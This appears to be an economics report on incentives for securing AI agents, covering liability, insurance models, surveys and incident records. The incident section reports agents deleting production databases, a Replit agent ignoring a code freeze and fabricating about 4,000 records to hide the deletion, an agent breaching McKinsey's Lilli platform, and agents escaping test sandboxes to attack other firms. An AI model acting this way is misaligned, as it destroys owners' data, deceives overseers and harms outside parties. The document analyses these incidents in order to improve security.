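Deployers would pay more for a secure agent if they could recognize one. Anderson applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons" model of used-car sales to security products. In the model, sellers have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average value of $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers realize that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

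The same can happen in the market for agents. Suppose a secure agent costs its developer $50,000 more per customer and would save each customer $200,000 in expected losses. A retailer that thinks the developer's security claims have only a 20 percent chance of being true will pay at most $40,000 extra. An honest developer cannot recover the extra $50,000, so it drops the feature or leaves the market, and the retailer goes without protection worth more than it costs.

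In many markets, buyers learn about quality from experience, but experience may not show them whether an AI agent is secure. A retailer can easily see how many complaints its agent resolves, but it may never notice that the agent has been hijacked if it keeps resolving them. Anderson and Moore add that the vendor often does not know how secure its software is either. This makes the problem worse than in Akerlof's example, because even an honest seller may be unable to tell the buyer how secure the product is.

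Independent evaluation is an obvious remedy, but it matters who pays for it. Anderson compares the Orange Book, under which the American government evaluated products that it would itself rely on, with the later Common Criteria, under which vendors pay commercial laboratories and so could look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are not a representative sample. Model providers that commission tests of their own models, as Anthropic did with its 720 injection attempts, have a similar incentive to choose a lenient tester. Publishing the number and type of attacks helps buyers compare products, as long as providers also publish unfavorable results.

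### Companies that cannot pay

Making companies pay for the harm they cause works only if they have the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A company with $30,000 in assets has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one.

A hypothetical small developer runs agents for other businesses and has $3 million in assets. A successful attack would cause $10 million of harm to its clients and their customers, and the developer is legally liable for all of it. With the same attack risk and formula as for the retailer, the best security budget for society is $347,000. But the developer can lose only $3 million, so it spends about $145,000 and leaves an 8.2 percent chance of a successful attack. This costs society about $167,000 more than the best budget would. A developer with less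 than $500,000 in assets would spend nothing on security.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the legal standard of care owes nothing, and Shavell found that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. If courts required $347,000 of security, the developer could comply and face no further cost, or spend $145,000 and expect to lose another $245,000 in judgments. Complying is about $43,000 cheaper. In this example, any developer with more than $2.5 million in assets would spend the right amount under the negligence rule, even though the possible harm is four times that.

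However, a court would have to know that $347,000 is the right amount, and even the developer may not know that. The negligence rule also doesn't stop companies from deploying too many agents. A careful company doesn't pay for the harm an agent still causes, so it may run the agent even when that harm exceeds the benefits.

Limited assets also weaken the motive to buy insurance. If the developer bought $10 million of liability cover, 70 percent of the premium would pay for losses the developer would otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell (2005) examines minimum asset requirements as one answer to the problem, and compulsory insurance is another.

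### How much of the loss comes back

The retailer example assumes that the retailer bears none of its customers' $5 million loss. In practice, lawsuits, contracts and lost business make it bear some. If it had to bear half, it would raise its security spending from $216,000 to $287,000, and the cost to society of its underinvestment would fall from $54,000 to about $9,000. The first dollars of additional security prevent the most harm, so an imperfect liability system can still remove most of that cost.

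*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this share as the critical variable in whether companies will deploy too many unverified agents. It predicts that competing deployers will release large numbers of unmonitored agents and leave the worst losses to society. This prediction is theoretical and depends on companies facing little liability in practice.

Contracts work best between businesses. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that do not. A large retailer could likewise refuse to connect its agents to those of partners that lack specified controls. Its customers are in a much weaker position. If 100,000 of them share the $93,000 benefit of better security, each gains 93 cents, which is too little to justify reading the terms of service or negotiating them. Contracts can also move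 losses away from the party best able to prevent them. Anderson and Moore observed in 2006 that software vendors had passed most of the risk from their products on to others. They also doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors bear that risk.

The law could do more by making firms pay for the damage they pass on. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a firm with that liability would invest whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, or $300,000, so both firms would buy protection at $150,000. But someone would have to establish where an attack came from. In the Pan Am case, experts needed months of forensic work to identify the bag. With AI agents, a victim might have to trace a planted instruction through several companies' logs, which may not exist.

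How liability divides between deployers and model providers is also unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company's liability is relatively clear, but the American provider's is unsettled. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive. The uncertainty matters because each party controls different precautions. The retailer can cap refunds, but only the provider can retrain the model. If the retailer alone is liable, the loss affects the provider only through the price of its model, and in Tsoy's analysis that price reflects only part of the loss.

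Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, but lists harms that liability handles badly. Some have causes too remote for a court to trace, some exceed what a defendant could pay, and some involve foreign companies with few assets in the victim's country. Weil adds that liability does not by itself produce enough safety research. A developer that discovers a better defence against prompt injection cannot easily stop competitors from copying it, so the developer gets only part of the benefit.

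Concern for reputation can fill some of these gaps. A retailer that leaks its customers' addresses may lose those customers, and it will count the lost sales as its own loss even if competitors gain them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that market forces already supplement liability for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's buyers. Insurers therefore have more to correct where a failure would be catastrophic and the victims are not customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but this conclusion narrows the market in which insurers could claim to improve safety. Reputation also depends on customers learning whose agent failed. Someone whose card details leak may have given them to dozens of companies, and a retailer whose agent relayed an attack may not know that it did.

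## Surveys, budgets and incident records on agent security

In the models, companies underinvest when failures harm people they don't have to compensate, or when they misjudge their own risk. Testing this prediction requires data on what companies spend to secure their agents, how much harm the agents still do, and how much of that harm another dollar of spending would have prevented. Surveys provide some data on spending and incident records provide some on harm, but the effect of another dollar is much harder to determine.

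### What companies report about their controls

Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, has published two relevant surveys, *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026). BCG, another consulting firm, questioned heads of security. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about AI in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

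| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 3,235 directors and executives involved in their companies' AI work, 24 countries | Whether the company has a mature model for governing autonomous agents | 21% do |
| Deloitte, April–June 2026 | 501 managers and executives at US companies that were at least piloting agents | Preparedness for agents in risk, security and governance | 39% "prepared" or "highly prepared" |
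| DSIT, August–December 2025 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Whether they have cyber security practices to manage AI risks | 24% do |
| BCG, March 2026 | 302 heads of security | Which AI controls they have adopted | 41% have a formal AI governance policy, 23% monitor or log agents, under 20% detect prompt injection |

Trout and colleagues contrast Deloitte's 21 percent with a survey published in January 2026 by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the Lloyd's insurance market in London. In that survey, 45 percent of responses rated policyholders' precautions as adequate to reduce AI risk to an acceptable level in most cases. Another 37 percent rated them adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18 percent rated them inadequate. Trout and colleagues conclude that many insurers underestimate the risk.

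The two results are hard to compare. Deloitte's respondents judged their own companies, and only on agents. The Association's respondents were nearly all underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. They judged other companies, using a definition of AI that included self-driving cars. "Mature" is also a higher standard than "adequate".

Deloitte's 21 percent figure for mature governance is less alarming than it looks, because only 23 percent of the companies surveyed used agents at least moderately and 25 percent did not use them at all. A company whose only agent summarizes meetings has little need for a mature governance model. The share of heavier users that have one matters more, but the figure does not show it. Deloitte printed the survey question under most of its charts but not beside this figure, so it is also unclear what respondents took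 "mature" to mean.

The 2026 Deloitte survey avoids the first problem, because every company in it was at least piloting agents. Both the sample and the question changed, so the rise from 21 to 39 percent does not show progress. Deloitte also found that many companies with large deployments limited their agents to low-risk, low-return work. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption for fear of errors. Both findings fit Choi's model, in which a company can reduce its risk by deploying less instead of spending more on security.

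DSIT's figure is the most trustworthy of the four because DSIT has nothing to sell and designed its survey to represent UK organizations. But the figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and it includes businesses that are only considering AI and so have little to protect.

The underwriters' confidence rests on very little evidence. The Association offered them 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, with no more than 19 for any one scenario. For the scenario in which an AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline, the percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so probably eight or sixteen people answered. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. An insurer with so little information cannot charge careless customers more, whatever it thinks the average customer's risk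 is.

### Surveys by security vendors

Surveys that security companies pay for report much more trouble. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53 percent of organizations, and that 47 percent of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later the Alliance published *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), in which 65 percent of respondents reported such incidents.

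One organization thus published two estimates, 18 percentage points apart, within a week. The estimates evidently depend on who responds and what they count as an incident. Zenity gains from a high number, and people who worry about agents are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. In a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the access-control company Aembit, 68 percent of respondents said they could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. If that is true, many companies also can't tell whether an agent caused a given incident, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

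Many security teams have probably seen an agent misbehave, but the percentages can't be used to estimate losses. In the later of the two April surveys, 35 percent reported financial losses, but a $50 loss and a $5 million loss count the same in that figure.

### Security budgets

Heads of security surveyed by BCG reported that their companies' cybersecurity spending grew by 12 percent in 2025, more than the 7 percent respondents had expected a year earlier. More than 80 percent plan to keep increasing budgets into 2027. In a survey of 517 security leaders by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR, 2026), protecting language models and generative AI overtook cloud security as the top budget priority.

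Business spending on advanced AI, meanwhile, grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to figures that Trout and colleagues cite. The 12 percent increase covers all security spending, from laptops to office networks, so the gap between the two figures does not show whether companies underinvest in agent security. Suppose a company spends $10 million on security, including $100,000 on agent security. A 12 percent increase adds $1.2 million. If a quarter of that goes to agent security, spending on it rises to $400,000, also a 300 percent increase.

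Security spending also does not have to grow as fast as use. The retailer in the earlier example should spend $216,000 to protect against a possible loss of $5 million. If the possible loss quadruples to $20 million, the best budget rises to $532,000, about two and a half times as much.

Spending more on ordinary security may also do little to protect agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's analysis of 357 public AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that no standard cyber control would have applied to 329 of them, and that such controls would have helped only partly with the other 28. Kenneally runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, so she benefits if their existing checks look inadequate. Her sample also includes failures such as biased decisions, which few people would expect cyber controls to prevent.

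Some companies may have good reason to spend little. Among UK businesses that had a breach or attack, DSIT found that the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95 percent put it at £4,000 or less. These figures are the businesses' own estimates of their losses and may leave out most of the harm to customers. DSIT also warns that a survey of this size can miss rare, very expensive incidents. The models predict the most underinvestment in those two cases, when customers bear the harm or when it exceeds what the company could pay.

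### What went wrong in four incidents

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. No attacker was involved, according to Salangsang (2026) in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The agent used an API token, a credential that lets one program control another, with far more permissions than it needed. The backups were also deleted, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a backup the agent couldn't access would have made it much less serious. Salangsang gives no figure for the loss. PocketOS initially bore it, and a cyber policy might not pay for it, because such policies tend to be written for losses caused by intruders.

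The company lost its own data, so an externality does not explain this failure well. More likely, someone misjudged the risk or did not know what the token allowed. Suppose restricting the token would have taken $200 of an engineer's time and losing three months of records costs $500,000. The restriction would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the loss by more than one in 2,500. Failures to take precautions this cheap are the best evidence in the incident record of underinvestment. The precautions look more worthwhile in hindsight, though, because companies that issued tokens just as carelessly and lost nothing do not make the news.

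Most UK businesses already apply the same precaution to people; DSIT found that 73 percent restrict administrator rights. PocketOS needed only to place the same restriction on its agent, not to buy a new kind of security product.

Replit, which sells a coding agent, had a similar failure in 2025. According to Trout and colleagues, the agent was told to freeze all changes but deleted a customer's production database, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The agent had write access to live data, and the freeze was only an instruction to the model. A read-only credential would have enforced the freeze. The incentives differed from those at PocketOS because Replit designed the agent's safeguards and the customer owned the data. The customer could have kept separate backups but could not redesign the agent.

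Trout and colleagues describe a third case, in which the agent was the attacker and exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours it could read and change the platform's database, which held the instructions governing the AI's behaviour. An attacker with that access could have altered the advice that consultants received without changing any other software. Stricter separation between the database and those instructions would have limited the possible damage. Trout and colleagues mention no actual loss.

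In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped controlled test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) notes that the attacks caused no reported damage. The missing control was containment, which should prevent an agent under test from reaching other companies' systems. This is the clearest externality of the four, because the developers decided how well to isolate their tests and the companies outside had no say. A company that detects an intrusion must pay to have it investigated, even if no damage is found.

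None of these accounts estimates the harm in money, so they cannot show how large a security budget would have been justified. They do show that different problems can look alike in a survey. PocketOS had sufficient reason to protect its own data but failed to do so, and better information might have been enough to change that. The developers' tests put other people's systems at risk, so the developers may need to face liability before they spend more on security.

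### Are incidents becoming rarer?

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series, each scaled to its starting level: public reports of generative AI incidents, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The disclosures include figures such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent, tokens processed, and business spending on models, with spending counted twice.

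From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, or about 100 percent a year for incidents and 350 percent a year for usage. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years. This ratio fell whichever single data series Trout and colleagues left out, to between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. It rose only when they dropped both the public reports and the lawsuits, and they attribute that rise partly to missing data for 2023.

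The bigger problem is that the series don't directly measure harm from companies' agents. A banned account counts as an incident even if the ban prevented any harm, and most of the usage is consumers chatting, not companies running agents. Public reports roughly doubled while business spending on models grew 25-fold, but journalists were unlikely to write 25 times as many stories even if every use had stayed equally dangerous. The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and its users' messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did the analysis and has an interest in AI looking insurable.

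Even if the 80 percent fall is real, a fivefold rise in the cost of the average incident would leave expected losses per use unchanged. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. In 2025 a solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A growing number of families have brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think these could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

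This is weaker evidence than it looks. As the number of incidents grows, the worst one on record tends to get worse even if the typical one does not, just as the tallest person in a large crowd is usually taller than the tallest in a small one. Also, none of these cases involved an agent that could move money or change software. A better reason to expect larger losses is that companies are giving AI more access.

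### Incidents that nobody reports

All of these counts are too low, by an unknown amount. Deployers overlook some failures and have reason to hide the ones they notice, to protect their reputations. They also settle many lawsuits privately. Trout and colleagues add that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. In the UK, only 40 percent of businesses that identified a breach or attack told anyone outside the organization about the most disruptive one.

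Even public lawsuits are hard to count. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, but the litigation series in their index contains 173 for 2023 through 2025 because it uses a different database and a narrower definition.

Trout and colleagues suspect that companies and journalists are missing a growing share of incidents, because a failure that was news in 2023 is now routine. If they are right, the index's 80 percent fall overstates the real decline. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but regulators will keep much of that information to themselves.

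### Would more security have paid for itself?

Low maturity is underinvestment only if more security would have cost less than the harm it prevented. BCG comes closest to testing this. It found that companies with more AI-specific controls were far less likely to report significant harm from exploited AI weaknesses, data leaked to AI tools or employees' unauthorized use of AI.

The controls may not explain the correlation. A company that monitors its agents probably also has better staff and stricter habits, and a head of security who has just bought a control has reason to say that things are going well. Logging could bias the comparison the other way, because it uncovers incidents that other companies miss. The controls would then work better than the correlation suggests.

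BCG's comparison leaves out what the controls cost and how much harm to customers they prevented, so even a proven effect would not show whether organizations underinvest.

A randomized trial could separate the effect of a control from the quality of the company that buys it. Woods's figure of more than 8,600 organizations was for a trial on ordinary security incidents, which are rare. If agent incidents are anywhere near as common as the vendors' surveys suggest, a trial could be much smaller. If 47 percent of companies had an incident each year, a trial with about 130 companies would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect of a control that halved that rate. A model provider or insurer with enough business customers could run such a trial by giving the control to a random half of them first. A trial of that size would mostly measure small failures, and would probably see too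 few leaks of whole customer databases to show whether the control prevents them.

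## Models of how insurance changes security spending

Insurance could raise or lower what companies spend on securing their agents. The basic analysis, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972), distinguishes self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. For the retailer, a filter that catches planted instructions is self-protection, and a cap on refunds is mostly self-insurance. Buying insurance tends to replace self-insurance because both limit how much the retailer can lose.

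Insurance and self-protection can be substitutes or complements, depending on how the premium is set. If the insurer charges careful companies less, spending on security also lowers their premiums, which can offset or even outweigh moral hazard.

### What different policies do to the retailer's budget

The retailer in the Gordon-Loeb example should spend $216,000 on security if it counts only its own $5 million loss, for a total expected cost of $532,000. Suppose it buys full cover at a flat premium, which doesn't depend on its security spending. Security spending no longer saves it money, so it spends nothing, and the chance of a successful attack returns to 20 percent. The insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year and must charge at least that. The retailer therefore pays nearly twice its expected cost without insurance, so moral hazard hurts policyholders as well as insurers.

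A deductible restores part of the incentive to spend on security. With a $1 million deductible, the retailer has $1 million of its own money at risk and spends about $41,000 on security, which leaves a 14 percent chance of a successful attack. With a deductible of $500,000 or less, it would still spend nothing, because the first dollar spent on security would save it no more than a dollar. A low policy limit preserves much more of the incentive. If the insurer pays at most $1 million, the retailer bears the other $4 million and spends $183,000 on security, but the policy covers only a fifth of the loss.

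The insurer can instead tie the premium to security. Suppose the retailer has full cover, and the insurer takes $20 off the premium for every $100 that extra security cuts from its expected payout. The retailer then has the same incentive as if it bore one-fifth of the $5 million loss itself, so it again spends about $41,000. Adding a $1 million deductible raises spending to about $90,000. If the insurer takes off the full $100, spending returns to the original $216,000.

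*To insure or not to insure* (Li and Liao, 2025) assumes that the premium depends on the security a company has when it buys the policy, not on security added later. Li and Liao compare this to car insurance, where careful driving affects next year's premium but not this year's. Under that assumption, any policy that pays part of the loss reduces new security spending. Renewals can weaken this effect. If a claim would raise the retailer's later premiums by a total of $1 million, this would act like a $1 million deductible, as long as the retailer could not avoid the increase by switching insurers.

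Li and Liao also add an attacker who chooses how often to attack. Since insured companies protect themselves less, the attacker does best by attacking just often enough to make the company buy insurance. This result depends on a doubtful rule for when companies buy, which compares the premium with the claims the company would make at its insured level of security, even though the company would protect itself better if it stayed uninsured. Suppose a policy with a $1 million deductible costs $400,000. Under this rule, the retailer would buy it once the chance of an attack reached 50 percent, even though buying would raise its expected cost from about $347,000 to $500,000. Li and Liao acknowledge that attackers often don't know who is insured, which makes the strategy even harder to carry out.

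### Why buyers of insurance might spend less even at a perfect price

Companies buy insurance because they fear a large loss. A retailer that cared only about average cost would not buy it, because premiums have to cover the insurer's expenses as well as its claims. The fear of a large loss also affects what companies spend on security.

Suppose the retailer is worth $8 million and its owners judge losses by the percentage of their wealth they lose. Losing $5 million is then about seven times as bad for them as losing $1million. Without insurance, they would spend about $283,000 on security. With full cover, at a premium that equals expected claims and fully reflects their security, they would spend $216,000. Uninsured owners spend the extra $67,000 for peace of mind, which insurance provides more cheaply. Insurance therefore makes the owners better off, but it leaves the customers whose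 data the agent holds less safe.

*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, the insurer assesses a company's security before selling it a policy (pre-screening) and gives a discount for a good score. The company puts more effort into security when the scores are more accurate. But when there is only one company, it never puts in more effort with insurance than without it, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

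The proof assumes that more effort always makes losses more predictable, which is false for some all-or-nothing losses. For example, reducing the chance of a disaster from 80 to 50 percent makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose attacks on the $8 million retailer's agent succeed 80 percent of the time, and halving that chance costs $1 million. Uninsured, the owners would spend only about $851,000, because they might pay for protection and still suffer the loss, which is the worst outcome. With full cover at a fully responsive premium, they would spend $1 million. Insurance and self-protection are complements in this case, as Ehrlich and Becker said they could be. However, a company with such a vulnerable agent may have trouble finding an insurer.

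In Khalili and colleagues' model, the company pays a base premium minus a discount for each unit of measured security. Inaccurate measurements therefore make the premium unpredictable. If the retailer saved a dollar of premium for each dollar of measured security, a typical measurement error of $100,000 would shift its premium by $100,000. Customers buy insurance to avoid such uncertainty, so the insurer has to offer a smaller discount per unit when its measurements are poor.

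### Liability, limited assets and overconfidence

An insurer pays only for what its policyholder loses or owes. If the retailer's customers bear their own $5 million loss from an attack, the premium doesn't reflect that loss, and even a fully responsive premium leads the retailer to spend only $216,000 on security. If the retailer is also liable for its customers' losses, the insurer covers $10 million, and a fully responsive premium leads the retailer to spend $347,000, the best amount for everyone. But a retailer with enough money to pay for those losses would spend $347,000 even without insurance, because liability alone gives it enough reason to.

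Insurance can do more to correct underinvestment in security when a company cannot pay all it might owe. The small developer in the earlier example, which has $3 million in assets and could owe $10 million, spends about $145,000 on security when uninsured. The table shows what it would spend if the law required it to insure the full $10 million, alongside what the retailer would spend with full cover for its own $5 million loss.

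| Share of the change in expected loss that the premium reflects | Retailer's security spending | Developer's security spending |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $216,000 | $145,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $0 | $41,000 |
| 20% | $41,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | $73,000 | $145,000 |
| 50% | $124,000 | $216,000 |
| 100% | $216,000 | $347,000 |

Insurance strengthens the developer's incentive to invest in security once the premium reflects more than 30 percent of the change in expected loss, because the developer already acts on 30 percent of its liability without insurance. The retailer already acts on all of its own loss, so even a perfect premium would only preserve its incentive. An insurer with mediocre information could therefore improve security at thinly capitalized companies while making well-capitalized ones less careful.

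Below 30 percent, compulsory insurance makes the developer less careful. At 20 percent, it raises the chance of a successful attack from 8.2 to 10 percent. Victims would at least receive compensation, which they mostly would not have got from a bankrupt developer.

The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily. Even if the policy were priced perfectly, security and premiums would cost the developer about $794,000 a year, roughly twice what it expects to pay uninsured. Some developers would close rather than pay, which is a good result if their agents cause more harm than benefit.

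An insurer could similarly increase security spending at a company that underestimates its risk. The retailer that puts its 20 percent risk at 5 percent, for example, spends only $58,000. An insurer that knows the true figure could get it to spend more if extra security lowered the premium by over a quarter of the reduction in expected loss. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves a related result, that insurance can raise a user's protection when the insurer is more cautious about losses than the user and more aware of how the user's actions affect them. Woods modelled one way an insurer might come to know more than its policyholders, by pooling evidence from attacks on them about which controls work.

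Yet the overconfident retailer has little reason to buy insurance. It expects to lose $158,000 a year at its chosen level of security, so it would probably consider the premium overpriced: an insurer that estimated the risk accurately would charge at least $316,000, even after the retailer had improved its security. Insurance could improve security most at companies with too few assets or too much confidence, but these companies are among the least likely to want it.

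### When companies can infect one another

Models in which one company's security affects other companies reach conflicting conclusions about how insurance changes security spending. *Design of Network Architectures* (Shetty, 2010) presents one of the pessimistic models, in which a network has many identical users. The chance that an attack on a user succeeds is that user's own vulnerability multiplied by the network's average vulnerability. If both are 50 percent, the chance is 25 percent. Each user ignores the benefit its security brings to others, so all of them spend too little even without insurance.

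Shetty then adds competing insurers to the model. If they cannot observe how secure their customers are, insurance always makes the network less secure. According to *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, a paper based on the same model, an insurance market usually cannot survive under these conditions, and where one does, it covers only a small fraction of the damage.

Even when insurers can observe each customer's security perfectly and enforce a required level at no cost, the network still becomes less secure with insurance unless the possible damage is small compared with a user's wealth. Insurers offer full cover in this case, and users are better off than without insurance. The small-damage exception matches the complementary case above. When little is at stake, users barely protect themselves, attacks usually succeed, and insurance makes protection a less risky purchase.

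Perfect information isn't enough to correct underinvestment, because insurers compete. Suppose an insurer required the retailer to spend $347,000 on security to protect its customers, although the retailer was not liable to them. Security and premium together would cost the retailer about $571,000. A rival insurer that required only $216,000 of security spending could offer the same cover for a total of $532,000, and the retailer would switch. In Hofmann's 2005 model, as Shetty describes it, competing insurers do not reach the best level of prevention even if the law makes everyone buy insurance, but a monopolist that charges different policyholders different premiums can.

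Lelarge and Bolot were more optimistic. In an earlier report, *Une nouvelle perspective sur la sécurité dans Internet grâce à l'assurance*, they found that investment in security has a tipping point and that insurance can push companies past it. Their 2009 model assumes that insurers can see whether a customer has protected itself and set premiums accordingly. Shetty notes two further differences. Users in that model choose only whether to protect themselves, not how much, and the model includes only policies with full cover, leaving moral hazard for later work.

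The earlier example of the retailer and the delivery company helps explain the disagreement. Protection costs each firm $90,000. It is worth $80,000 to a firm if its partner is unprotected and $100,000 if its partner is protected. If neither is protected and premiums exactly tracked expected losses, buying protection would lower a firm's premium by $80,000, so neither would buy it. If the insurer offered a discount of slightly more than $90,000, both would buy protection. The insurer could then withdraw the extra discount without either firm dropping protection, because it would now be worth $100,000 to each.

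If protection costs $150,000, a temporary incentive doesn't work. The insurer would have to keep rewarding each firm's protection by more than it saves in that firm's claims. A rival insurer could then offer to cover one of the firms without protection for a little over $100,000, relying on the other firm to stay protected. The firm would accept, since this is cheaper than buying protection. Shetty's model has no tipping point that would keep users' spending from falling, because they can always spend slightly less.

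The models therefore differ in whether they assume an insurer can reward a customer's security by more than that security reduces the customer's own claims. To do this, the insurer must be able to observe security, and it must either face little competition or need only to push its customers past a tipping point.

Khalili and colleagues show how an insurer without competitors could profit from doing this. In the $150,000 case, both firms go unprotected and each expects to lose $280,000. The insurer could offer each of them full cover for $100,000 on condition that both buy protection, and drop the condition if either refused. Each firm would pay $250,000 for protection and cover, saving $30,000, while the insurer would collect $200,000 and expect no claims. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment, because each firm is paying partly for a guarantee that the other will protect itself.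 They find that such an insurer can make money even from companies that care only about average cost, and that security can be better than without insurance if the screening is accurate enough.

The model gives each company a single level of security effort, which the insurer measures before the policy starts. But a retailer could pass the assessment in January, connect its agent to a new payment tool in March and remove an inconvenient approval step in June. Selling a commitment to security would then require checks during the year. Without them, the delivery company would be paying for a guarantee that no longer held.

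Most of the literature is closer to Shetty's side: according to *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey, most papers do not find that cyber insurance gives companies more reason to protect themselves. Khalili and colleagues' review sorts the exceptions by their assumptions. Security improves in models where customers must buy from a single insurer that seeks the greatest benefit for society. In a model by Yang and Lui, it can also improve when insurance is voluntary and insurers compete, but only if insurers can observe customers' security. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) also relies on a single insurer and compulsory purchase, with only partial cover so that users still have a reason to defend themselves.

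Few real markets fit that assumption fully, but it can hold in part. A large insurer may cover several companies whose agents deal with one another, so it pays less in claims across all of them when one improves its security. Suppose an attack on the retailer's agent also costs other companies $5 million, and the retailer's insurer covers a tenth of that. The insurer gains from rewarding security as if the retailer's loss were $5.5 million, which would raise the retailer's spending from $216,000 to about $232,000. The best amount for everyone is still $347,000. An insurer would have much reason to correct the externality only if it covered a large share of the connected companies.

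Cohen, He and Liu (2026), in *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence*, extend the pre-screening approach to large populations of companies that differ in their fear of losses, their security costs and how accurately an insurer can assess them. In their numerical examples, an insurer earns more by offering two contracts than one, because customers with different attitudes to risk choose different contracts, but further contracts add little. These comparisons measure the insurer's profit, which can rise without any improvement in security. Cohen and colleagues also argue that better audits and monitoring could let insurers cover more risk when companies' losses are closely linked. Their model links companies through the average effort of other companies, which is different from a single flaw in a shared AI model that affects them all at once.

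### When insurers could reduce harm

Trout combines this theory with case studies of other insured risks and asks when insurance has a "net regulatory effect", meaning that it reduces harm even after accounting for moral hazard.

In his framework, insurers can improve on existing incentives only if something has distorted them. Such distortions include limited assets, competition that disadvantages companies that spend on safety, overconfidence, managers' short horizons, and the hope that the government will rescue a company or pay for the clean-up. Insurers could therefore reduce the harm caused by the judgment-proof developer and the overconfident retailer, but not by a well-informed retailer with ample assets that pays for all the harm it causes. How much insurers actually reduce harm depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

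Insurers make more effort with large commercial customers, because a $20,000 inspection makes sense for a $100 million policy but not for a $1 million one. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A small retailer with a customer-service agent is more likely to get a questionnaire.

How much insurance improves security depends on the kind of risk. Crime is difficult for insurers because attackers adapt and may move from a well-protected company to its neighbour. Fast technical change makes it hard to predict which precautions will work. Liability insurers can also reduce claims by helping customers avoid blame, as well as by preventing harm. For example, detailed logs of what an agent did might help engineers fix it, but they might also help a victim's lawyer. Trout therefore expects insurance to work better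 under clear and strict liability, because there is less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

Trout finds that specialist insurers and mutuals do the most to prevent losses. A mutual's policyholders own it, so they benefit directly when claims fall, and they often know more about the risk than an outside insurer could learn.

Competition between insurers has mixed effects. It can reward the insurer that judges risk best, but an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower premium. Insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win business and collect data. A monopolist keeps more of the benefit of prevention, which fits the models of Hofmann and of Khalili and colleagues. But Trout argues that a monopolist might prefer to keep the standard of care low under a negligence rule. Courts tend to judge a company against common practice in its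 industry, so a higher standard would make more of the monopolist's policyholders liable.

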